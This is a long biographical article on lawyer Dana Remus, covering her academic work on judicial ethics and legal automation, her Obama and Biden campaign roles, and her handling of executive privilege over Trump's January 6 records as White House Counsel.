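# Dana Remus: Legal Ethics Scholar, Campaign Lawyer and White House Counsel

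## Education, law teaching and the route to the White House, 1997–2020

Dana Remus is an American lawyer who served as White House Counsel, the president's chief staff lawyer, under Joe Biden from January 2021 to July 2022. For most of the decade before 2015, she taught law and wrote about the ethics of judges and lawyers, and she took her first job in the executive branch at about forty. She ran ethics compliance in Barack Obama's White House, became general counsel of the Obama Foundation, and then led the legal team of Biden's 2020 campaign. Three months after she left the Biden White House, the Washington law firm Covington (2022) announced that she had joined as a partner.

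| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Degree from Harvard |
| 2002 | Degree from Yale Law School |
| Between 2002 and 2006 | Associate at Cravath, Swaine & Moore; law clerk to Judge Anthony Scirica |
| 2006–2008 | Drexel University, law faculty |
| 2008–2009 | Law clerk to Justice Samuel Alito |
| 2009–2013 | University of New Hampshire, law faculty |
| 2013–2017 | University of North Carolina, law faculty (on leave from late 2015) |
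| November 2015 – January 2017 | Deputy counsel for ethics, Obama White House |
| 2017–2019 | General counsel, Obama Foundation and the Obamas' personal office |
| 2019–2020 | General counsel, Biden campaign |
| January 2021 – July 2022 | White House Counsel |
| Since October 2022 | Partner, Covington & Burling |

Her academic field was professional responsibility, also called legal ethics, which covers the rules for how lawyers must treat clients, courts and the public, such as when a lawyer may reveal a client's secrets or must turn away a client whose interests conflict with another's. Judicial ethics covers the equivalent rules for judges, including when a judge must withdraw from a case. Government ethics, which Remus took up later, is a separate body of law that applies to officials whether or not they are lawyers and mostly concerns money, gifts and jobs.

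The White House Counsel advises the president on the legal side of official decisions. Kassop (2023), in *Obama's White House Counsels*, lists the traditional functions: advice on presidential powers, nominations to the executive branch and the courts, legislation, the ethics and record-keeping of White House staff, and relations with other departments, especially the Department of Justice. The president chooses the Counsel without a Senate vote and can dismiss the Counsel at will. The Counsel represents the office of the presidency, not the person who holds it, so a president accused of private misconduct needs a private lawyer. This distinction can be hard to apply. Borrelli, Hult and colleagues (2024), in *The White House Counsel*, quote Peter Wallison, who held the post under Ronald Reagan, as finding "no bright line" between noise from a president's opponents and matters of the president's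 personal conduct.

### Two clerkships and three law schools

Remus comes from New Hampshire and graduated from St. Paul's School, a boarding school there, in 1993. She rowed at Harvard and was an Academic All-American in her senior year, according to an Associated Press profile published in The Independent, *To navigate legal quandaries, Biden leans on low-key counsel* (2021). She graduated from Harvard in 1997 and earned her law degree at Yale in 2002.

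She then worked as an associate, a salaried junior lawyer, at Cravath, Swaine & Moore, a New York firm that advises large companies. She also clerked for Judge Anthony Scirica of the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, in Philadelphia. A law clerk typically spends a year helping a judge research cases and draft opinions. Accounts differ on when she worked for Scirica. Her biography at the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and scholars that drafts model laws, mentions both jobs without dates. A list of Alito's clerks from the A-Mark Foundation (2022) gives Scirica as the judge she clerked for earlier. She joined Drexel in 2006 and went from there to clerk for Alito, so she almost certainly clerked for Scirica in the four years after Yale.

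The A-Mark list dates her clerkship with Justice Samuel Alito to 2008–2009, while news profiles tend to give only 2008. Alito is one of the most conservative members of the Supreme Court, and had sat with Scirica on the Third Circuit until 2006. Scirica was a Reagan appointee, as ABA Journal's *Biden names former Alito clerk as White House counsel* notes. Alito's three other clerks that year were Andy Oldham, Michael Park and Jack White; Donald Trump later appointed Oldham and Park to federal appeals courts. The clerkship was unusual for a future Democratic White House Counsel, but few young lawyers would turn down a Supreme Court clerkship, so accepting one is little evidence of their politics.

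Her later conduct is better evidence of ties across party lines. In 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist Dana Milbank wrote about Alito rolling his eyes while Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg was speaking. Remus and another former clerk responded with a letter to the editor. According to The Advocate's *Biden Names Former Samuel Alito Law Clerk as White House Counsel* (2020), Remus wrote that Alito was a man of integrity who did not have "some deep and abiding disrespect for women." In the letter she defended his character, without committing herself to his reading of the Constitution. But she was a law professor with no obvious need to get involved, and praising Alito publicly was unlikely to win favour with Democrats. Friends who spoke to the Associated Press saw the letter as a mark of loyalty.

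In the summer of 2019, Remus taught a class at Duke Law School with Mike Lee, a Republican senator from Utah. Lee had also clerked for Alito, in 2006–2007, so they may have met through the justice's former clerks. The class was only a modest tie between them, and by then Remus had spent more than three years working for Obama. When Biden named her Counsel in November 2020, Politico suggested that her time with Alito could be "especially valuable" against a Supreme Court with a 6–3 conservative majority. This was speculation, since a former clerk may know how a justice thinks and can use that to frame an argument, but that doesn't guarantee the justice's vote.

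Remus began teaching between the two clerkships, when she joined the first faculty of Drexel University's law school in Philadelphia, according to her National Association of Women Lawyers (NAWL) biography. After the year with Alito she taught at the University of New Hampshire, and in 2013 she moved to the University of North Carolina (UNC), where she held tenure and specialised in legal and judicial ethics and the regulation of the legal profession. Her author's note in *Judicature*, a journal about the courts, lists articles in the *Michigan Law Review* and the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*, among others.

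### The ethics post in the Obama White House

In August 2015, while Remus was working on an empirical study of government lawyers, Obama's White House Counsel, Neil Eggleston, telephoned to ask whether she would interview for the job of chief ethics lawyer. She had agreed to spend the semester at Cornell Law School, where classes began in three days, so Eggleston suggested that she stop in Washington for a chat on her drive north. She left the West Wing "a little sad", she said, because she saw no chance of taking the job. Eggleston then kept it open for six weeks, Cornell's dean let her teach on a condensed schedule, and she started before Thanksgiving. Remus told the story to her old school's alumni magazine in 2021, in an interview with Matros in *Facetime*.

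By her own account, Remus started this post in November 2015, and the Associated Press agrees that she served for the final 14 months of Obama's presidency. Some summaries of her career date the post to 2016. UNC's *A Presidential task*, published in August 2016, describes her as already at work, with a team of six lawyers who advised White House staff on all aspects of government ethics and compliance.

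The central rules were in place before her appointment. On January 21, 2009, his first full day in office, Obama signed an executive order that Norm Eisen, a lawyer in the Counsel's office, had drafted. The order, Kassop explains, required every appointee to sign a pledge. The pledge restricted movement between government and lobbying in both directions and banned all gifts from lobbyists. The administration granted waivers to some officials, and Borrelli and colleagues report mixed reactions to the system. Critics objected that it shut out qualified people and treated a lobbyist for a charity like a lobbyist for a corporation.

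An ethics lawyer spends most of the day applying such rules to particular people. The Miami Herald's *Who is Dana Remus?* quotes the Federal Register, the government's official journal, which describes the Counsel's office as advising on "financial disclosures and conflicts of interest during employment and post employment". Senior officials first list their investments, income and debts on a form, and a lawyer compares the list with the work each official will do. An adviser on health policy who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict of interest, and usually resolves it by selling the shares or staying out of decisions that affect the company. Questions about gifts, often a single dinner or a ticket, need quicker answers. The lawyers also advise staff on what they may do while they look for their next job and whom they may lobby once they have it. Remus arrived when nearly everyone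 in the building would soon need a new job, so questions about later employment probably took up more of her team's time than they would have in the middle of a term.

Much of the work is teaching, which may have suited a professor. Borrelli and colleagues describe how Wallison, an earlier Counsel, sent every new appointee a detailed memo on the rules, then met them in groups of perhaps thirty to go through it and stress that the president would answer for their mistakes. In election seasons such as 2016, the office also separates campaign expenses from official ones and briefs staff on the Hatch Act, which limits federal employees' political activity. In an NPR profile, Michigan Public's *White House counsel stays behind the scenes while guiding Supreme Court nomination*, Valerie Jarrett, a senior adviser to Obama, recalled that the president wanted Remus to make sure that the staff "all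 colored well within the lines", and that she herself relied on Remus heavily.

Remus was one of several deputies in the Counsel's office. In the Miller Center's *Neil Eggleston Oral History, interview 2*, Eggleston explains that he chose to work without a principal deputy and met briefly with his deputies every morning. He also credits Remus with overseeing the transfer of White House records to the National Archives, which receives them when a president leaves office. Eggleston thought that no earlier administration had produced electronic records on Obama's scale. From about August 2016, the Archives brought its own servers onto White House property and began copying the records. By Eggleston's account, the White House's own servers were empty at noon on January 20, 2017.

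Eggleston also named her as the person in his office who handled the change of administration, which he remembered as disorderly. The incoming team had to sign a promise not to leak or trade on the information it received. Chris Christie, who ran Trump's transition, signed it, as far as Eggleston could recall. Trump's side then fired Christie and did not sign again for weeks. Four years later Remus worked for the incoming side in a difficult handover.

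Remus worked in the Obama White House for 14 of the administration's 96 months, and admirers have sometimes overstated her role. Eric Schultz, a spokesman for Obama, told *The New York Times* in 2020 that Obama had finished eight years without any scandal and that this was "largely a credit to Dana." Kassop also regards the administration as free of scandal, though Obama's Republican critics would dispute that, and she gives some of the credit to the 2009 order and to Eisen. Schultz's remark is better read as evidence that Obama trusted Remus, which his next decision supports.

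### The Obama Foundation

Remus had meant to go back to teaching. In the summer of 2016 she told UNC that she had new courses to propose, now that she had seen government lawyering from the inside. In January 2017 she extended her leave by six months to help the Obamas set up their foundation, the nonprofit behind Obama's presidential center in Chicago, and their personal office. After three months she had to choose, and she gave up her tenure and became general counsel of both organisations.

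Accounts differ on whether she left in 2019 or 2020. The earlier year fits better with Biden's June 2022 statement, quoted in Michigan Public's *Dana Remus made legal history in the White House* (2022), which thanked her for the "past 3 years" on his senior staff. She had not planned this sequence of jobs. That spring, she told law graduates at Drexel that she had decided "by what felt right" and wished she could tell her younger self to worry less.

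### The 2020 campaign

Biden's campaign was the first Remus had worked for. As general counsel, she oversaw its day-to-day legal operations, according to Fox News. In 2020 she shared the work on voter protection with Bob Bauer, who had the election experience she lacked. He had been general counsel to both of Obama's campaigns and, between them, his White House Counsel.

In July 2020 Biden announced that the campaign had recruited 600 lawyers and 10,000 volunteers for voter protection, The Keystone reported. In September the campaign added a special litigation team of hundreds of lawyers, according to PBS's *Biden assembles legal team ahead of divisive 2020 election*. Its leaders included Walter Dellinger, acting solicitor general under Bill Clinton, and Donald Verrilli, solicitor general under Obama. The solicitor general argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court. Marc Elias and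 his colleagues at the law firm Perkins Coie handled voter access and the accuracy of the count. Eric Holder, Obama's first attorney general, kept in touch with independent groups fighting their own cases, according to Law & Crime.

Republicans were preparing on a similar scale. Justin Riemer, chief counsel of the Republican National Committee, said in October 2020 that his side had been working for "well over a year" on recounts, election-day operations and lawsuits, according to an Associated Press report published by OPB, *Trump, Biden lawyer up, brace for White House legal battle* (2020). Washingtonian's comparison of the two campaigns' lead lawyers (2020) opened by suggesting that this could be the most litigated election in history.

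The Biden campaign said publicly that its lawyers would fight voter suppression and counter foreign interference and misinformation, according to Axios' *Biden campaign expands legal team ahead of election* (2020). Remus told *The New York Times* that the goal was a "free and fair election" whose results people could trust. Privately, the lawyers worried more specifically that Trump would refuse to accept a loss, a concern Biden had already voiced on television. The pandemic made this more dangerous because millions of people were voting by mail, some states would need days to count their ballots, and a candidate could use that time to call the count fraudulent.

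In the run-up to the election, Remus met every night with a group of senior lawyers, including three former solicitors general, to plan a response to Trump's baseless claims of fraud. They prepared to go to court at short notice and planned for challenges in Congress after the votes were counted. American voters formally choose electors, state by state, who then choose the president, and Congress counts the electors' votes on January 6. Under the law at the time, if one senator and one member of the House objected to a state's electoral votes, both chambers had to stop and vote on whether to accept them. A losing side could therefore challenge a result that the courts had left standing, or try to put forward a rival slate of electors. Remus briefed senators in advance on how to defend the legitimate slates from the key states.

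The group did not always agree. Dellinger told NPR that on one call Remus explained to three former solicitors general why they were all wrong and she was right, then moved to the next question. Verrilli said that she made "exactly the right judgments 100% of the time." Jeff Zients, a co-chair of Biden's transition team, thought that few people had done more to get Biden into office. All three men worked alongside her, and Remus declined to be interviewed for either of NPR's profiles. Their accounts are good evidence that she was in charge and that eminent colleagues accepted her decisions. But Verrilli's praise is an exaggeration, and none of the three named a decision that outsiders could check.

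After the election, Trump's campaign and its allies filed more than sixty lawsuits, and judges rejected nearly all of them. On November 27, three Republican-appointed judges on the Third Circuit, where Remus had clerked, refused to let the campaign revive its challenge to Pennsylvania's results. On December 11, the Supreme Court ruled that Texas had no standing to sue Pennsylvania, Georgia, Michigan and Wisconsin over how they ran their elections. Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas, would have let Texas file its complaint but granted no other relief.

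It is hard to say how much of this was the Biden team's doing. State and county officials were the defendants in most of the cases and did much of the defending, and many of the suits had little or no evidence behind them. Either strong preparation or a weak opponent would have produced much the same record in court. The planning about electors looks more impressive in hindsight, because it addressed a danger that many people thought remote in the autumn of 2020.

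Biden announced on November 17 that Remus would be his White House Counsel. The General Services Administration, which releases money and office space to an incoming president, was still refusing to recognise his victory and did not do so until November 23. Remus fought the legal challenges while screening candidates for the cabinet and the courts. Andrew Wright, who worked with her on the transition, remembered her as "not panicky". On January 6, 2021, Republican members of Congress objected to the electors from Arizona and Pennsylvania, and a mob of Trump's supporters broke into the Capitol during the count. Both chambers returned that night and voted the objections down. Remus took office two weeks later, and requests for Trump's records of January 6 were among the first hard questions she faced.

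## Scholarship on judges, lawyers and legal software

In most of her articles, Remus asked who should regulate judges and lawyers, and what clients and the public would lose if nobody did. She thought both groups had sometimes used self-regulation to benefit themselves, but she preferred reforming it to giving Congress control or leaving legal services to the market.

### Judges, and lawyers outside ordinary practice

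In *The Institutional Politics of Federal Judicial Conduct Regulation*, Remus (2012) traced how federal judges came to discipline one another. Before the 1960s there was no formal system apart from impeachment. A 1980 law let anyone file a complaint against a federal judge, but left judges to interpret its vague definition of misconduct and choose the penalties. Remus argued that the Judicial Conference, the judges' national policy-making body, used this power to strengthen its hold over individual judges and its independence from Congress. For years, when a scandal broke, members of Congress threatened to legislate, the judges fixed the problem themselves, and Congress stepped back.

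By her account, this pattern collapsed in the early 2000s. The Judicial Conference put off addressing judges' attendance at privately funded seminars for six years, and in 2006 members of Congress proposed an inspector general with power to investigate the courts. Remus opposed the bill because politicians could use such an office to punish judges for their rulings. She also thought the judges' defence of the status quo inadequate. A committee led by Justice Stephen Breyer had found that judges mishandled five of the 17 high-profile complaints it studied, usually because a chief judge had failed to appoint investigators.

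Remus proposed putting lawyers, academics and members of the public on the committee that writes the judges' code of conduct, with each group choosing its own representatives. She also wanted binding rules to replace the code, which the committee's chair had called essentially advisory. She did not address when a judge must withdraw from a case, because the system treats that as part of deciding the case. Scirica, the appeals judge she had clerked for, commented on a draft.

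The plan relied heavily on the American Bar Association, the largest lawyers' organisation, to restrain judges and Congress. Yet Remus had warned in an earlier article, *Just Conduct*, that the bar had used state conduct rules to draw judges too close to lawyers. She expected Congress and greater publicity to prevent this in the federal courts. Her prediction was untested, because federal judges had largely excluded the bar from the process after 1980.

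In *Out of Practice* (2014), Remus examined licensed lawyers who work as compliance officers, lobbyists, consultants or bank trust officers. She called their work quasi-legal, meaning that legal training is useful for it but a licence is unnecessary. ABA Journal's *Do JDs in nonlawyer corporate roles require new ethics model?* quotes her description of an "ambiguous boundary zone between law and business" where lawyers' ethical duties are unclear. For example, bank customers may assume that a trust officer with a law licence owes them a lawyer's duties. Remus also worried about "ethical arbitrage", in which lawyers in these jobs help companies behave unethically. She proposed more disclosure, rules for lawyers moving into such jobs, and minimum standards for everyone with a law licence.

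Other ethics scholars gave their views in the ABA Journal's *It's time to look at regulation of 'quasi-legal' work done by lawyers*. Deborah Rhode of Stanford saw a strong case for more disclosure and regulation. Peter Joy of Washington University doubted that putting lawyers in corporate jobs caused misconduct, since a lawyer running a compliance department ought to produce more compliance. Paul Paton of the University of the Pacific thought a wider definition of legal practice could stifle innovation. Joy's objection is hard to dismiss because nobody had measured the harm. Remus said that a solution would require empirical research into who these lawyers were and what they did.

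### Predictive coding

During discovery, a stage before trial in an American lawsuit, each side must hand over the relevant documents that the other side requests. A large company may have millions of emails to sort. Keyword searches miss relevant documents that use different words and return many irrelevant ones that contain the keywords.

Predictive coding is software that learns from documents lawyers have already sorted and then sorts the rest. In early versions, senior lawyers marked one or two thousand documents as responsive or not responsive to the other side's request. The software estimated which words and phrases were associated with responsive documents, then gave every remaining document a probability of being responsive. In a later method, lawyers review the highest-ranked documents, the software updates its rankings based on their decisions, and the process repeats until the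 top documents no longer look relevant. A federal judge approved the use of such software in 2012. Several studies found that it had higher recall (the share of all responsive documents found) and precision (the share of selected documents that were responsive) than human reviewers.

In 2014 Remus advised caution about using software to review documents in discovery. Supporters hoped that the software's consistency would reduce the cost of discovery and the long-standing abuse and mistrust in the process. Remus accepted that lawyers needed help with enormous sets of documents, but she argued that those who ignored the software's drawbacks would unintentionally hand control to vendors and computer scientists. In her view, lawyers had an ethical duty to study the tools and help design them.

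She later gave an example of the risk in *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, written with the MIT economist Frank Levy (Remus and Levy, 2017). They pointed out that people often write differently when they are recording something damaging. An email about buying "two pounds of flounder" might mean that an illegal deal has gone through. Software trained on ordinary messages can miss such a message and give no warning. Some products reduce the problem by also looking at who wrote to whom and when, but a lawyer has to know enough to choose one.

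### How Remus and Levy made their estimate

The article began from a 2011 *New York Times* headline, "Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software". Remus and Levy thought such predictions lacked basic information about how lawyers spend their time. They got this data from Sky Analytics, which examines law firms' bills for corporate clients. It supplied anonymised invoices from 2012 to early 2015, and the 2014 invoices alone came to $2.31 billion. Each entry had one of 114 standard billing codes, which Remus and Levy grouped into 13 tasks.

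The sample covers corporate work at law firms and leaves out solo lawyers, who make up about 40% of the American profession, and the temporary contract lawyers who do much of the document sorting. The billing codes are also imprecise. A research director at a large firm told the authors that clients dislike paying for legal research, so firms may bill it under another heading, such as "legal analysis and strategy". This may be why research accounts for only 0.5% of hours at the largest firms.

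To judge what a computer could take over, Remus and Levy asked whether a task had enough structure to turn into instructions. Some instructions are explicit rules, such as finding every opinion by a certain judge. Others come from a statistical model. To predict a judge's rulings, for instance, a programmer could estimate

Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + ε

where Y is 1 if the plaintiff wins and 0 if the defendant does. Each X is a feature of the case, each β is the weight that the judge's past decisions imply for it, and ε is the part of the outcome that the features leave unexplained. The model works only if the judge treats similar cases alike and the new case resembles the old ones. If all the past plaintiffs were women, it may go wrong when the plaintiff is a man.

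Document review in a lawsuit passes this test well, because one standard of relevance applies to the whole collection. Due diligence, the investigation of a company before a deal, passes only in part. Software can pull a given clause out of thousands of contracts, but lawyers also look for problems nobody expected. Remus and Levy thought legal writing mostly failed the test. Other commentators had pointed to computer-written baseball reports as a sign that automated briefs were coming. Remus and Levy replied that a baseball game has a fixed structure and a final score, while a lawyer can use the same precedent to support either side. Negotiation, interviews and court appearances also scored badly, because they depend on unscripted conversation.

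They then sorted the 13 tasks by how strongly software would affect them and assumed a saving in hours for each group. In the table, they multiplied these savings by the hours billed at firms with more than 1,000 lawyers.

| Effect of software | Tasks | Share of hours | Assumed saving | Hours saved per 100 billed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Document review | 4.1% | 85% | 3.5 |
| Moderate | Legal analysis and strategy, document drafting, case administration, due diligence, legal research | 39.7% | 19% | 7.5 |
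| Light | Court appearances, legal writing, advising clients, fact investigation, other communications, negotiation, document management | 56.0% | 5% | 2.8 |
| Total | | 99.8% | | 13.8 |

Remus and Levy based their published total of 13% on 2014 hours, while the shares above cover the whole period, which probably explains the small difference. They assumed that law firms, which are slow to buy technology, would take five years to adopt the software, and so estimated a loss of 2.5% of hours a year. By comparison, output per hour across American business had been growing by slightly less than 1.5% a year.

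The savings figures have little to do with law. Remus and Levy assumed the 85%, setting it high to avoid underestimating the effect. The 19% comes from a bank that scanned its paper checks and reorganised the staff who handled problem ones. The bank cut its staff by 28%, from 650 to 470, and the authors credited two-thirds of that cut to the scanning. The 5% comes from a study of electronic records in 42 medical practices. Remus and Levy called the exercise "imprecise at best" and admitted that some readers might find it unhelpful.

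The total depends most on the rating for legal analysis and strategy, which takes up 28.5% of hours. The moderate rating assumes a saving of about 19% of that time, which contributes 5.4 of the 13.8 points. With a light rating, the total would fall to 9.8%, and with a strong one, it would rise to 32.6%. The authors chose moderate because software could already predict some judges' decisions and handle narrow problems, but clients still needed someone to interpret the predictions. One program, DoNotPay, had helped drivers overturn 160,000 parking tickets, but few of those drivers would have hired a lawyer. These reasons are sensible, but they don't show that the saving is near 19%. The invoices can't settle it either, because they record how long lawyers spent on strategy, not how much of that time a machine could save.

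Remus and Levy also questioned the common belief that software mainly threatens junior lawyers. Associates in their first two years spent 8.5% of their billed time on document review, against 1.1% for partners. But they also spent twice as large a share as partners on investigating facts, which is hard to automate. Applying the same savings to each group gives a loss of 16.7% for these associates and 12.1% for partners, so juniors were more exposed, though not dramatically. Document review had taken only 6% of hours in 2012, before predictive coding was widely used. Firms and their clients had already moved much of it to cheaper contract lawyers. Remus and Levy therefore blamed the weak job market mainly on an oversupply of lawyers, which the 2008 financial crisis had made worse.

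### The forecast and later evidence

In their 2015 book *The Future of the Professions*, Richard and Daniel Susskind expected "increasingly capable machines" to take over many professional tasks, working alone or with non-specialist users. The law professors John McGinnis and Russell Pearce predicted in 2014 that machine intelligence would end lawyers' monopoly. Remus and Levy complained that forecasts about an undefined future were impossible to prove or refute. Their own analysis looked ahead roughly a decade from the technology of the time, and they conceded that this "admittedly linear" approach might underestimate radical innovation.

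Large language models, which learn general patterns from huge amounts of text, can now draft a brief or a contract and argue either side of a case without the question-by-question training that the legal research tools of 2017 needed. In a randomised trial published in 2025, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues gave law students either an OpenAI reasoning model or a legal research assistant that used AI. Productivity rose on five of six tasks, with significant gains of between 34% and 140%. If lawyers used those gains only to save time, they would need about 25% to 58% fewer hours for the same work. That range falls between the 19% and 85% that Remus and Levy assumed for moderate and strong effects, and is far above the 5% they assumed for legal writing. The participants were students doing short, set tasks, so the savings in a law firm could be smaller, but the best models of late 2026 are much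 more capable than the ones the students used.

Moving legal writing from light to moderate adds only 1.6 points to the estimate, but giving both writing and legal analysis a strong rating would raise it to about 42%. That is too high if lawyers must still check everything, and checking has proved necessary. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Remus and Levy had worried about this kind of failure, in which software gives a bad answer without warning the user.

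The two authors did better on employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 790,000 lawyers' jobs in the United States in 2016 and about 865,000 in 2024. The National Association for Law Placement reported that the law school class of 2024 had the highest employment rate on record. A mass displacement of lawyers had not begun by 2024, though these figures reveal little about the effect of the models released since, and firms may take years to change how many people they hire.

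The growth in jobs doesn't show that the 13% estimate was right. Remus and Levy assumed a constant amount of legal work so that every hour saved would count as an hour lost, and they knew this was unrealistic in the long run. They compared lawyers with bank tellers. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers in each branch, but cheaper branches led banks to open more, and for a time the number of teller jobs grew. By many estimates, more than three-quarters of Americans' civil legal needs go unmet, so cheaper services could bring in new clients. In a lawsuit, each side may also use the time it saves to fight harder. The Susskinds' view of what machines would be able to do has proved more accurate than the 2017 ratings. The monopoly that McGinnis and Pearce expected to end still exists.

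### Why they still wanted professional rules

In the second half of the article, Remus and Levy agreed with many of the legal profession's critics that its rules obstruct useful software. The main obstacle is the ban on practising law without a licence. Courts applying the ban to an online service such as LegalZoom, which produces wills and other documents from a customer's answers, ask whether the service merely copies down what the customer says or gives advice, and either description can fit. The ban also treats a program like an untrained person, although a program may be reliable at a task that nobody should give to an amateur. Bar associations often appear to be protecting their members' income when they enforce the ban.

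Remus and Levy thought the opposite mistake was just as easy to make. In 2015 a federal appeals court considered a contract lawyer's claim for overtime pay, to which professionals are not legally entitled. The court reasoned that sorting documents by set criteria was not practising law, since a machine could have done it. They objected that the court had not asked how a machine does the work differently, or what new errors might follow.

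They argued for regulation by imagining a program that could predict perfectly whether the tax authorities would audit a wealthy person and accept a trust set up to avoid tax. The client would get an accurate probability, but no reasons for it and no advice to obey the law, and nobody would ask whether the client wanted an aggressive scheme. If everyone planned this way, people would come to see the law as whatever they could get away with. The argument doesn't depend on faulty technology, because the imagined program makes no mistakes. Part of the argument has dated, since a chatbot can now explain a tax rule and urge the user to comply, although it has no licence to lose if it helps with an illegal scheme.

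A harder objection is that most people with a legal problem have no lawyer for software to replace. Remus and Levy answered with a principle of proportionality. Under it, a cheap program that performs worse than a lawyer may be good enough for a parking ticket or a simple will, but not for a custody dispute. They did not want to leave that choice entirely to clients, many of whom cannot judge the risk, so they proposed regulators drawn mostly, but not only, from among lawyers. This proposal is the weakest part of the article, because they had just described how the bar's self-interest distorts its decisions, and they left the design of a better regulator to future work.

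Remus (2017) extended the case against relying on the market in *Reconstructing Professionalism*. She argued that lawyers help citizens take part in the legal system, stand up to powerful opponents and refuse clients' unlawful demands. This work depends on trust and loyalty, she argued, which a simple exchange of services for a fee tends to undermine. Two years later she was less willing to side with the profession. In *Reclaiming the Role of Lawyers as Community Connectors*, Levi, Remus and Frisch (2019) considered whether lawyers should keep their exclusive right to represent people when so many of the poor go without help. One side wanted the profession itself to meet this need, and the other wanted to limit lawyers' exclusive right to the work they actually do. Levi and colleagues concluded that each side was partly right but oversimplified.

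## White House Counsel, 2021–2022

Remus was in her mid-forties when she became White House Counsel on January 20, 2021. Democratic presidents have usually given the job to judges or to eminent lawyers close to retirement. She built a staff of 33. White House officials told the Associated Press, in a profile The Independent published, that she had looked for kindness, diversity and teamwork. About 65% of the staff were women, 40% were people of colour and 20% were LGBTQ+. Most had a background in public interest law, which includes defending poor people in criminal cases and bringing civil rights suits.

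Remus was not among the many senior advisers Biden had known for years. Ron Klain, Biden's chief of staff, thought this distance was useful because Biden knew she was giving him legal, not political, advice. Susan Rice, the domestic policy adviser, said that Remus didn't use the law "as a cudgel to prevent creative policymaking", so people trusted her when she told them they couldn't do something. Neil Eggleston, her former boss in Obama's White House, told NPR that she delegated well while keeping final responsibility.

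These were friends and colleagues, speaking while she was in office. Her official letters are stronger evidence of what the office did. But the Counsel writes on the president's behalf, so the letters set out Biden's position, which Remus may not have fully shared.

### Trump's January 6 records

On August 25, 2021, the House committee investigating the January 6 attack asked the National Archives for records from Trump's White House. Many were of a kind normally covered by executive privilege, a president's power to keep certain internal communications from Congress and the courts so that advisers can speak frankly. The Constitution doesn't mention this privilege, but the Supreme Court has long recognised it, as Judge Patricia Millett explained for the federal appeals court in Washington in *Trump v. Thompson* (2021). Congress or a court can overcome it by showing a strong enough need.

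A former president can also claim executive privilege, even when a rival holds the office. Under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, the government owns a president's official papers. If a congressional committee requests a former president's papers, the Archivist, who heads the National Archives, must notify both the former president and the sitting one. Each has 30 days to claim privilege. If the former president does so, the Archivist asks the sitting president whether to uphold the claim. If the sitting president upholds it, the Archivist withholds the papers unless a court orders their release. If not, the Archivist releases them after 60 days unless a court forbids it. The regulations setting out this procedure date from 2017, Trump's first year in office.

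Remus sent her first answer to the Archivist, David Ferriero, in a letter on October 8 (White House, 2021). Biden had decided that claiming privilege was "not in the best interests of the United States". She wrote that Congress needed the facts to legislate and that there was already enough evidence to justify its inquiry. She added that nobody should use the privilege to hide "a clear and apparent effort to subvert the Constitution itself".

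That same day, Trump claimed privilege over 46 pages, including logs of his calls and visitors on January 6, draft speeches and three handwritten notes from the files of his chief of staff, Mark Meadows. Remus (2021) wrote back that Biden did not uphold the claim. She told Ferriero to release the pages after 30 days, half the usual wait, unless a court intervened.

Remus tried to keep Biden's decision narrow by calling the circumstances "unique and extraordinary" and limiting it to the papers he had reviewed. A general waiver could have exposed his own files after he left office. On October 25, in a letter from the White House (2021), she gave the same answer on the next two sets of papers. Trump had claimed executive privilege over 724 pages in them, including talking points about voter fraud and a draft executive order on election integrity. This time the committee agreed to put off its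 request for 50 pages.

The next set of records included 511 pages from the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. On December 17, Remus (2021) told Ferriero that the committee had made a further concession, agreeing to withdraw or defer its request for a significant portion of them. Any sitting president has reasons to keep such papers closed, and negotiating let Biden protect them without endorsing a claim by Trump. Remus also delayed the release of six other pages by 30 days so that Trump could continue his lawsuit.

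On February 15, 2022, Remus told Ferriero to hand over Trump's visitor logs in 15 days, according to The Hill's *Biden orders Trump visitor logs turned over to Jan. 6 panel*. Remus noted in her letter that Biden's White House already treated most of its own logs as public, so he could hardly argue that Trump's were too sensitive to release. The exchange continued until she left office. For example, the National Archives (2022) informed Trump that the committee had agreed in April to take certain officials' files first and defer some of its other requests.

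Trump had sued on October 18, arguing that the committee had no valid legislative purpose and that releasing the documents would make it harder for future presidents to get candid advice. A district judge refused to block the release, and the appeals court upheld her decision on December 9. Judge Millett, writing for the court, drew heavily on Remus's letters. She gave weight to the reasons in them, the limits Biden had set, and the month or more his staff had spent reviewing each batch of documents. Trump had not named any document whose release would do particular harm. Millett concluded that he would lose under any of the legal tests he had proposed.

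In *Trump v. Thompson*, an order of January 19, 2022, the Supreme Court let that result stand but narrowed the ruling. The justices reasoned that if Trump would have lost even as the sitting president, the appeals court had not needed to decide how much weight a former president's claim deserves, so its remarks on that question were not binding. Justice Brett Kavanaugh added that a former president must be able to win a claim even when the successor opposes it, or advisers will fear that a political opponent may soon publish what they say. Only Clarence Thomas would have blocked the release. Samuel Alito, for whom Remus had clerked, recorded no dissent.

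McElvein and Wittes (2022), in *Trump Loses Big on Executive Privilege*, thought the order was still a heavy defeat for Trump. Witnesses such as Meadows, whose claims of privilege Biden had also declined to support, were unlikely to do better than Trump. In February the justices declined to hear the case in full. Biden had won on the facts of January 6, but the justices had not decided who controls the privilege when two presidents disagree.

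Eggleston thought Remus's legal reasoning was sound, but said that "every time there's a precedent you kind of worry" that someone will misuse it. Trump's lawyers had predicted that presidents would start waiving privilege whenever a predecessor belonged to the other party. Millett replied that self-interest would restrain them, since every president becomes a former president.

In June 2025 Trump's White House waived executive privilege for nine former Biden aides whom a House committee wanted to question about Biden's mental fitness, according to Axios' *Trump denies 9 former Biden aides executive privilege* (2025). A deputy counsel wrote to the lawyers of one aide, Neera Tanden, that claiming privilege was not "in the national interest", given the "exceptional circumstances". Mark Rozell, a scholar of executive privilege, called the reasoning "strikingly similar" to that of the 2021 letters.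 Just Security reported that in July the White House told Biden's former doctor that the matters under investigation were "unique and extraordinary".

The borrowing became more obvious in March 2026, when Trump released some of Biden's records. *Trump rejects shielding Biden records from Senate probes in executive privilege showdown* (Oliver and Colton, 2026) quotes Trump's counsel, David Warrington, demanding a "full accounting to ensure nothing similar ever happens again". Remus had used exactly those words about January 6, and Warrington applied them to the alleged concealment of Biden's decline and the use of an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature. Biden denied that anyone had signed documents without his knowledge.

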